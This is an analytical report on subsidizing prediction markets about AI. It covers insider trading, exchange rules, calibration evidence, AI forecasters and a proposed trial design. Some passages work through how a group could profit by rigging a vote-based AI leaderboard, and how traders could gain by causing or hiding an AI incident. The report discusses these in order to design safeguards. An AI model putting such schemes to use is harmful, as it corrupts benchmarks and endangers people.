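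Wired also reported an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The company looked at account age, trading history and bet size, among other things. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

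Nobody has publicly connected these accounts to the dismissed employee or to any other employee. The thirteen accounts could belong to one person who worked out the launch date from public hints. The figures also don't show how many new accounts made large bets on OpenAI events and lost.

In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential", risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025, and made about $1.2 million (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). According to Fortune (2026), the bets were on whose names were trending most in Google searches that year. If the allegations are true, his bets gave the public early information about a list that Google was about to publish anyway.

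Insider trading in a company's shares can wrong its shareholders, but an event contract has no shareholders. The Google charges rest instead on the engineer's duties to his employer. An AI company's staff have similar duties, which still apply when a market's sponsor wants an accurate price.

### New rules at companies and exchanges

Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had updated its policy to ban such bets explicitly before it dismissed the employee. Semafor contacted more than 100 businesses, including banks and law firms, in early 2026 and found that few had explicit rules, though more have adopted them since. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* lists several, including the gun maker Smith & Wesson, which bars staff from any event contract connected to the company. Goldman Sachs's ban extends beyond its own affairs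 to bets on financial markets and political events that could create a conflict of interest, according to The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets sources say*.

The two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, announced tighter rules on 23 March 2026. Polymarket now prohibits trades by people who can influence the event, and trades that would violate a duty of trust or confidence, even when the trader got the information secondhand (Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026)). In June, Kalshi began scoring each market for insider risk before listing it. Quartz reports that customers must disclose where they work if the score is high enough.

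Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi also uses software to look for traders who win more often than they should, an employee says in Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. That method would not catch an insider trading on the incident contract, because the insider needs to win only once.

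The CFTC's head of enforcement said in his first public remarks in the job that insider trading law applies to event contracts (Chepkova, 2026, *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*). According to Lowenstein Sandler, the agency filed its first insider trading complaint over event contracts on 23 April, against a US soldier who had helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president. The soldier has pleaded not guilty to related criminal charges. Investigations should become easier once the new reporting rules require exchanges to collect traders' identities.

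### What longshot bets reveal

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (August 2026) looks for likely insiders among Polymarket's traders. It examines 78,496 longshot bets by 12,355 accounts, where a longshot is a bet of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. It labels 556 of these accounts "Orcas", its term for the most likely insiders. An Orca bets on only one or two types of market and wins at least 75% of its longshot bets.

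The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that 152 Orcas were active in markets on military events and had together won more than $8 million. Orcas earned an average return of 132%, while Whales, the paper's term for large, frequent traders, lost 2%.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers selected Orcas partly for winning, and some accounts get the same record by luck. The average account in the study made about six longshot bets. Someone with no special knowledge who made six unrelated bets at 35 cents would have about a 2% chance of winning five or more. If all 12,355 accounts had bet this way, about 275 would have passed the 75% test by luck. The real number could be much higher or lower, since accounts differ in how often they bet and at what prices, and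 an Orca also has to specialize.

Other evidence doesn't depend on how the researchers defined Orcas. More than half of the Orcas placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account. In an earlier analysis, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 52% of all longshot bets on military markets paid off, compared with the 35% at most that would be expected if prices were accurate. Many of those bets were probably on the same few events and so won or lost together, which makes the figure less certain than it would be if the bets were independent. It is still better evidence that insiders trade on military markets than that any particular account belongs to an insider.

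The researchers could not identify the account owners. The money often passed through companies that hold funds for thousands of customers, and only an authority with subpoena power can find out whose it was.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that around major military events, Orcas bet first, and the Whales and automated accounts that followed them took most of the overall profits. A sponsor may therefore pay a large part of its subsidy to people who watch suspected insiders instead of studying AI. A manipulator could also attract these followers by opening a new account and placing one large bet.

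### Traders who can decide the outcome

Some traders can cause or prevent the event they are betting on. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* reports that CFTC staff consider contracts especially easy to manipulate when one person or a few people control the outcome. Many AI contracts are of this kind. If a model is due for release on 15 June, a manager who holds No on its release by that date can win by postponing the launch for a day. A chief executive can settle a contract on whether the company will announce AGI by writing a single post.

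Even outsiders may be able to change the result of a contract that resolves on a leaderboard. Chatbot Arena's rankings depend on ordinary users' votes, and researchers have found that coordinated votes can shift rankings of this type. For example, people who recognize a model's style can keep voting for it regardless of the quality of its answers.

Suppose the second-placed model is close behind the leader, and a contract that pays $1 if it finishes first costs 20 cents. A group buys 50,000 contracts for $10,000 and spends $15,000 on organizing votes. If its model finishes first, the group collects $50,000, so the scheme is profitable on average if it has more than a 50% chance of working. Subsidizing the contract makes this easier, because the group can buy more contracts before the price rises.

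Current rules give limited protection. A contract shown on Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* bars employees of the leaderboard and anyone with important nonpublic information from trading. A plan to rig the vote is arguably such information, but the exchange could enforce the rule only if it learned of the plan. Under Kalshi's terms for a similar contract, revisions to the leaderboard after the contract expires don't count, so the riggers would still get paid if the site removed their false votes the next morning.

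A sponsor can make rigging harder by settling the question on a model's average rank over a month, and by letting the judge delay the ruling while the site checks for suspicious votes. For a question about dangerous capabilities, it is safer to pay an independent laboratory to run a test that doesn't depend on votes.

### Could the contract reward a disaster?

The most serious objection to the incident contract is that somebody might cause an incident to win the bet. If the price starts at 5 cents, the market maker can pay Yes buyers at most about $30,000 in profit. A culprit could make more if other traders had bet heavily on No. For example, if they had pushed the price down to 1 cent, a later Yes buyer could gain up to about $46,000, with $16,000 of it coming from the No traders. On a platform with an order book, every offer to sell Yes increases the amount a culprit could win.

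These sums are small compared with what a person able to cause $1 billion in damage could gain elsewhere. Someone who shorted $300,000 of an AI company's shares before a 10% fall would make the same $30,000, and could place a much larger bet in the stock market. The contract therefore adds little financial motive for a disaster on that scale. But raising b to $97,000 to pay for better research would also raise the trader's possible profit to about $290,000.

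Smaller events are more worrying because they are easier to cause. A contract on whether a particular developer will report a break-in by one of its models next quarter might open at 20 cents with b at $10,000. Yes buyers could then make up to $16,094, and a tester might cause the event by leaving one test system connected to the internet. To keep Yes buyers' maximum profit below $2,000, the sponsor would have to set b no higher than about $1,240.

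Traders who hold No contracts can profit from hiding an incident. When the Yes price is 5 cents, new No buyers can gain at most $513 from the market maker, so the temptation is weak. At 50 cents, they can gain up to $6,931. Large existing positions can create a stronger temptation. Under the draft rules, evidence has to appear by 30 June 2030, so an employee who held 20,000 No contracts would collect nothing if the company published its findings on 29 June and $20,000 if it waited until July. A company facing lawsuits over a disaster has far stronger reasons to keep quiet than a market payout, but the person who schedules the report might not.

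The contract also rewards people for exposing an incident. An outside investigator who found proof that an AI system had caused a bank failure could buy Yes and then publish the proof. This is a benefit because companies hold much of the evidence on this subject, provided that the investigator obtained the proof lawfully.

Exchanges may still refuse the contract. Kalshi says it lists no markets on violence, so it might accept the version about $1 billion in losses but reject the one about 100 deaths.

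### Rules a sponsor could adopt

Each of these rules costs the sponsor some information.

| Rule | How to enforce it | What the price loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI companies' staff | Identity checks, employer records | What staff know, including outside their own company |
| Require traders to disclose their employer | Employment checks before large payouts | Trades by staff who fear exposure |
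| Cap each person's contracts | Identity checks that link accounts | Part of what a very confident trader knows |
| Halt trading before announcements | Pauses on a published timetable | Warnings during the pause |
| Run a separate market inside a company | Company accounts | Outsiders' knowledge, and all public value if the company keeps the price secret |

Excluding staff is the simplest rule to explain, but Kalshi's experience with elections shows how it can fail. Kalshi compares its customers' names with federal records of paid campaign staff, and its head of enforcement told ABC News that this has prevented hundreds of insider trades. But NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* found someone in those records who had traded on a race they were working on. AI companies publish no such records, and an employee can ask a friend to place the bet. On Polymarket's international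 exchange, which does not require customers to identify themselves, the rule would depend almost entirely on traders' honesty.

Employers are better placed than exchanges to enforce restrictions on insiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026) advises companies to search the platforms regularly for contracts about themselves, and to forbid staff to help others trade on confidential information. An AI company could bar all staff from contracts about its own products. It could also bar those who handle incident reports or unreleased test results from the incident contract, while other staff could still contribute their general expertise to it. An exchange can't easily check what somebody's job involves, so this narrower rule needs the company's cooperation.

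Disclosure lets more people trade. The sponsor could publish how many Yes and No contracts AI staff hold in total, without naming anyone, and withhold winnings from traders who lied about their employer. It would need to check only the few people due large payouts. But disclosing a trade to the sponsor does not make it lawful, since the trader's duty is to their employer.

A cap on each person's holdings should count contracts, not dollars, because a small stake buys many contracts at 5 cents. With a limit of $500, an insider could still buy about 7,060 Yes contracts and make $6,560. A limit of 1,000 contracts would reduce the insider's profit to about $950, but it would also cut the expected profit of the researcher who believes the probability is 10% from $207 to $48. A limit of 7,500 contracts is a better compromise. That is just enough to move the price from 5 to 10 cents, so the researcher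 would keep the full $207, while the most an insider could make from a starting price of 5 cents would fall from nearly $30,000 to about $7,000. The cap also limits the reward for causing an incident, though a group of accomplices could each buy up to the limit.

A two-day trading halt before the launch of OpenAI's browser would have stopped the 13 new accounts from betting when they did. Insiders who expect a halt may trade before it begins, but that would at least give the public an earlier warning. Halts are harder to use for incidents, because a sudden one would reveal that a company was about to announce something. Companies could instead publish incident reports on fixed days, such as the first Monday of each month, though they should never delay urgent safety warnings to fit the schedule. Trading would halt before each of these days, even if there was nothing to report.

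A company could also give staff a lawful way to share what they know by running its own market. The company might give 200 employees equal starting balances in a play currency, ask whether its models will cause a reportable incident in the next six months, and pay winners from its own funds. With b equivalent to $1,000 and an opening price of 5%, the market maker would cost at most about $3,000. Managers should see only the price, not individual trades, because employees might otherwise avoid pessimistic bets. People who could cause or conceal an incident should not take part.

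An outside sponsor might offer to pay for this market if the company agreed in advance to publish the market's weekly average price. Without that commitment, the company could publish reassuring prices and withhold alarming ones. Until publication, the internal price would also be inside information. An employee who saw it reach 20% while the public incident contract was still at 5% could profit without knowing anything else, so the company would have to bar everyone with access to the internal market from trading on the public one.

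## Testing whether the prices are reliable

The incident contract will resolve only once, and the result will be weak evidence of whether 5% was a good forecast. If there is no incident, a price of 1% or 10% would have looked just as reasonable. A sponsor can judge such prices only by scoring many forecasts together.

### How to score forecasts

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and so on. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose five of 100 possible AI incidents happen. One forecaster gives each of the 100 a 5% chance. Another gives ten of them a 50% chance and the other 90 a 0% chance, and all five that happen are among the ten. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide which incidents to prepare for.

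The two forecasters differ in their Brier scores, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better). The first scores 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475, and the second scores 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025.

Rare events produce low Brier scores even for people who know nothing except how often such events happen. The Brier skill score allows for this by comparing a forecaster with someone who always states the base rate, the share of all the events that happened:

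skill = 1 − Brier score / (base rate × (1 − base rate)).

A perfect forecaster scores 1. In the example, the first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.47. Someone who gave every incident a 0% chance would score about −0.05, despite being right 95 times out of 100.

### How a good average hides bad forecasts

Suppose a platform has 1,000 contracts priced at 5 cents. Of these, 950 are on routine subjects and have accurate prices, so about 48 pay out. The other 50 are on AI disasters, each with a true probability of 20%, so about 10 pay out. Overall, 5.8% of the contracts pay out, which is within the range that chance alone would produce if every price were right. The platform's overall calibration chart can therefore look excellent even though its AI prices are a quarter of what they should be.

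Real data contain errors that partly cancel in this way. On Kalshi, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a price of 75 cents corresponded to about an 89% chance in politics and a 69% chance in weather. An equal mix of these contracts would pay out 79% of the time and look nearly calibrated. Mixing time horizons can also hide errors. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), such mixing combines bets on unlikely outcomes made long before the result with confident bets made shortly before it.

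A platform's overall accuracy rate can mislead even more. Polymarket reported in 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before resolution, counting a price as accurate if it was on the correct side of 50 cents. But *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) points out that 74% of Polymarket's Yes/No markets resolve to No. Someone who always guessed No would therefore have been right about three times in four.

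Fan and colleagues instead looked at unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, such as military strikes. They dated 208 of them by the first qualifying news report and checked the prices one day earlier. Prices were at least 50 cents for only 56% of these events, compared with all 51 central bank decisions in their comparison group. Traders knew the dates of those decisions in advance.

That 56% measures how well prices work as an alarm, and a low figure doesn't prove that the prices were wrong. If the incident contract trades at 5 cents and an incident happens the next day, it will count as a miss even if 5% was the right probability. Because the sample contains only events that happened, some would count as misses even if every price were right. A government that wants warning of an AI incident should therefore choose a threshold below 50% and accept more false alarms.

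Prices also contain much more information about whether an event will happen than about when. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a strike at 20% by the end of February and 75% by the end of the year. Fan and colleagues studied 282 sets of contracts that differed only in their deadlines and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. If the incident contract rose to 40 cents, that would suggest an incident had become much more likely, but not that it was days away. Adding contracts with earlier deadlines would help, since warnings based on a whole set of deadlines were right more often than those based on one contract.

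### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a sponsor suspects that events priced at 5% really happen 2% of the time. With a one-sided test that wrongly rejects an accurate price 5% of the time and detects the error 80% of the time, the number of resolved questions needed is approximately

((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.03)² ≈ 250.

Among 250 questions priced at 5%, we would expect 12 or 13 events if the price is accurate and five if the true rate is 2%. Detecting that the price is wrong would take about 150 questions if the true rate were 10%, and about 2,700 if it were 4%.

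A sponsor who runs 250 subsidized markets that open at 5%, with b at $1,000 each, should expect to lose about $50,000 to traders. Finding 250 independent questions is harder. Five contracts, each on whether a different AI developer will disclose a break-in next year, may all depend on the same new hacking technique or disclosure law. If questions come in groups of ten and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, the sponsor needs about 700 questions instead of 250.

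Counting trades instead of questions makes a sample look far larger than it is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* analyzes 353 million trades, and its margins of error became about 50 times wider when it accounted for trades on the same event. The study excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95, so its results don't cover a contract that has fallen to 2 cents.

### What Manifold's AI markets show

The most direct evidence on AI questions comes from Manifold. The August 2026 blog post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* used an AI model to collect the site's resolved Yes/No markets and compared their prices three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before resolution. It excluded the roughly one-third of markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders.

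| Topic | Markets | Base rate | Early skill | Halfway | Late skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |

Three days after opening, prices on AI safety questions were only slightly better than the base rate. Raw Brier scores don't show this because they don't adjust for how often questions resolve to No. The figures in the table imply early scores of about 0.164 for AI safety and 0.171 for US politics, so without that adjustment AI safety looks like the easier subject.

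Newly opened markets that resolved about a year later were barely more accurate than the base rate. Accuracy rose with trading volume, but most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 mana, and markets with more than 10,000 mana were no more accurate, or even less so. If this pattern also applied to real money, a sponsor would do better to put small subsidies on many questions than large ones on a few. But volume was not randomly assigned, and one commenter suggested that entertaining markets may attract more trades and also be harder to predict.

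Early prices were too high by about eight percentage points on average, but the error fell to one point near resolution. Some of this probably came from more than 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved to Yes. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and notes that a distortion can survive if few informed traders bet against it. Subtracting eight points from every AI price on Manifold would be a mistake.

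A second commenter found a more serious problem, look-ahead bias. The analysis had selected markets by their final number of traders and their actual lifespan, which nobody could have known when traders set the prices. Lifespan can reveal the outcome. Under the draft rules, for example, the incident contract can't resolve No until after 2029, so if it lasted only a year, the answer would have to be Yes. Sorting markets by lifespan therefore sorts them partly by outcome, and the base rate for each lifespan includes information that traders did not have. Comparing early prices with that base rate could make the forecasts look less skillful than they were.

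The author conceded the point and tried to correct the bias, but found that when a market resolves early, Manifold replaces its planned closing date with the resolution date. The author decided to hide the post because it was surprisingly hard to avoid the bias while keeping the same markets at all three points. The topic scores are still useful as a rough ranking, but the result about year-long markets needs a new study that records each market's planned closing date when it opens.

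### Accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading, over their last ten days. Prices predicted outcomes well overall and became more accurate as contracts neared their close. But buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average, after fees. If 5-cent contracts did as badly as the whole group, they paid out about 2% of the time. Many contracts in the group cost only a cent or two, however, so the error at 5 cents may be smaller.

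Higher volume did not remove this longshot bias. When Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by total volume, prices failed the test for accuracy in every group. The bias was largest in the group with the least trading, but it did not shrink steadily across the other four. The bias may have weakened in 2025. Paying interest on positions would not eliminate it, because it is this large even within ten days of a contract's end. Bürgi and colleagues show that modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities would be enough to produce it.

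The average return on cheap Polymarket contracts depends on how they are weighted. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight. They gained 4.1% when contracts on the same event were first grouped, because events with many contracts tended to have worse returns. Weighted by money, they lost 19.3%, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. In the technology category, the closest to AI risk, cheap purchases lost about 21% with equal weights, so a 5-cent contract with that return would be worth about 4 cents.

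Both platforms' records suggest that a 5-cent price on a disaster is more likely to be too high than too low. But a few surprises can change these averages a lot. A week before Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, lost power, traders gave him a 1.9% chance of being out by the end of February 2026, according to Mancino and colleagues. Someone who had bought only that contract would have multiplied their money more than fiftyfold. One serious AI incident could likewise turn years of losses on cheap AI contracts into a profit.

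Studies that relate accuracy to liquidity contradict each other. In short-lived cryptocurrency markets on Polymarket, *OpenMarket* (2026) reports that prices were more accurate when the gap between buying and selling prices was narrowest than when it was wider, with Brier scores of about 0.162 and 0.185. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.3 million markets, reports smaller errors in markets with wider gaps. It attributes this to selection, because obscure markets with wide gaps attract informed specialists more than casual traders. Neither result shows how accuracy would change if a sponsor narrowed the gap by paying for liquidity.

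### Forecasts of AI progress that have resolved

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict how well AI would do on four benchmarks by mid-2022. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13%, but it was about 50%. They expected 57% on a broad test of academic knowledge, but the result was about 68%. Their forecasts for the other two tests, of image and video recognition, were within a few points.

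In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

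One of those questions was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and AI systems did it in July 2025. A single event cannot prove that 2.3% was wrong. The results on all the AI questions may also share one cause, faster general progress than forecasters expected, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Still, forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics in two separate exercises, which is a reason to doubt low probabilities for rapid AI progress.

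The wording of a contract on the Olympiad would also have affected when it resolved. OpenAI had former medalists grade its model's answers, while the competition's own graders marked Google DeepMind's. A contract that paid out on "gold-level performance" could have resolved after OpenAI's announcement, but one that required official grading would have had to wait for Google DeepMind's.

These exercises were not subsidized markets, and most of the forecasts were made long before the results. In a market that stayed open, traders could have corrected their forecasts as AI improved. The same experts also put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Since the two groups were equally accurate overall, their record so far gives a sponsor little reason to prefer either number.

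### Would a panel or an AI forecaster be better value?

In the past, a sponsor who wanted a good forecast without a market had to hire people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems now do similar work almost immediately.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and comparing them with forecasts on newer questions requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with a human baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment sells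 superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus has more recent comparisons between bots and humans. In its summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin (Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. The margin depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. In the Metaculus Cup, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August (de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

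AI forecasters have found it harder to improve on an active market. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that betting odds had a Brier score of 0.469 over the tournament's 104 matches, and the best of four AI agents had 0.471. On ForecastBench, many questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that the leading general-purpose models add almost nothing to a liquid market's price, while superforecasters added far more in the one round of human forecasts available.

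These results are encouraging for markets that already have many traders, but they provide little evidence about the incident contract, whose price might come from a few dozen people. A sponsor could easily find that an AI forecast is more accurate than the price of a thinly traded contract and costs a few dollars instead of thousands.

Long-range questions about AI are a harder test for every method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says it is still unknown whether AI forecasters' calibration extends to vague, distant questions such as when AGI will arrive. Alexander adds that researchers still have to test conditional questions, such as how a policy would change a risk.

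Human panels are worth paying for when a question needs judgment and the sponsor wants to inspect the reasoning behind it. Panelists can explain their reasons, revise the question and admit that they don't know. But markets may combine opinions better. *Crowds Believe in You* cites a large forecasting tournament in which market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the forecasters' probabilities.

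For public evidence, the sponsor should therefore buy AI forecasts first and a small panel second. The reason to subsidize a market is then to gather private evidence, such as what an investigator or an engineer knows about a near miss. The sponsor can't hire these people directly without knowing who they are, and an AI forecaster that reads public documents won't find what they know.

### What AI traders do to a subsidized market

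AI forecasters can also trade, and a sponsor should expect bots to arrive wherever there is a subsidy to collect.

Bots can profit from corrections too small to be worth a human analyst's time. Correctly moving the incident contract from 5% to 6% earns about $10, which is enough for a program that costs a dollar to run. Bots can also monitor the contract all night and reverse a manipulator's trade before anyone reads the false price.

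However, bots may take most of the subsidy for information the sponsor could have bought more cheaply. If public evidence supports a forecast of 10% and the market opens at 5%, the first bot to trade collects the reward meant for a researcher. The sponsor can avoid this by asking several AI forecasters for estimates beforehand and opening the market at the median. To profit, traders then have to know something the forecasters did not.

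A market full of bots may also contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to. In the World Cup study, the four agents rarely disagreed about who would win, and when they all agreed, they were wrong about a third of the time. Bots built on the same models could push the incident contract to a wrong price and treat each other's trades as confirmation. It is sensible to treat the market price as strong evidence in a busy market, but bots that do this in a quiet one would fail to correct a manipulated price. When the sponsor asks AI systems for comparison forecasts, it should hide the market price from them.

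### A trial with a stopping rule

To find out whether subsidies improve prices, a sponsor has to subsidize a random selection of questions and compare them with the rest. Brodey's pilot had no such comparison group. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold showed that random assignment is practical on a large scale.

The sponsor could write 240 questions about AI that resolve within six to twelve months, on subjects such as benchmark results, disclosed break-ins, new laws and product recalls. It would sort them into 120 pairs with similar topics, deadlines and AI forecasts. An outsider would toss a coin to decide which question in each pair gets the larger subsidy. The two questions should not be so similar that traders can copy the price of one to the other, because the larger subsidy would then improve both prices and appear to have no effect.

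Every market would use the LMSR and open at the median AI forecast. The liquidity parameter b would be $1,000 in the subsidized markets and $100 in the others, since a market with no subsidy might never produce a price to score. If a typical question opens at 30% and traders end up certain of the answer, the sponsor should expect to lose about $81,000 in total. The sponsor would need about $159,000 in reserve in case every event happened.

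The scoring has to be fixed before trading starts:

- The score is the Brier score of the average price over one week, centered on the halfway point between the opening date and the *planned* deadline. This avoids the look-ahead bias in the Manifold analysis.
- If an event happens before that week ends, the sponsor uses the average price over the seven days before the first public report, or over all the days since opening if there were fewer than seven.
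- Every question counts, including those that nobody traded.
- To reduce the effect of luck, the sponsor subtracts the Brier score of the opening AI forecast on the same question. What remains is how much traders improved on that forecast or made it worse.

The subtraction matters because some questions will have surprising outcomes regardless of the subsidy. If prices typically end up about ten points from the AI forecast, 120 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.03 in the Brier score. Without the subtraction, the sponsor would need about 460 pairs. Brier scores for AI markets on Manifold improved by roughly 0.03 between the markets' third day and their halfway point, so the target is ambitious but realistic.

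The programme would end if the subsidized markets did not beat the others by at least 0.02 on average. If subsidies had no effect, the programme would have about a 5% chance of passing this test by luck. That chance would be higher if several pairs depended on the same event, so the sponsor should limit how many questions any one company or announcement can decide.

The programme would also end if the prices added nothing to what AI forecasters could supply by then. On the last day of each scoring week, the sponsor would ask the same AI systems for a new forecast without showing them the subsidized market's price. If the average of that forecast and the price did not have a better Brier score than the forecast alone, the sponsor would be paying for a market that only collected public information.

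If the trial fails, much larger subsidies might still work. With b at $1,000, an analyst who correctly moves a price from 30% to 60% can expect to earn only about $190, which won't pay for a month of work. Repeating the trial with b at $10,000 would cost about $810,000. Before spending that much, the sponsor could pick 20 new questions, pay an analyst $2,000 to research each one, and check whether the published findings improve the AI forecasts. If they don't, larger subsidies for the same research are unlikely to help.
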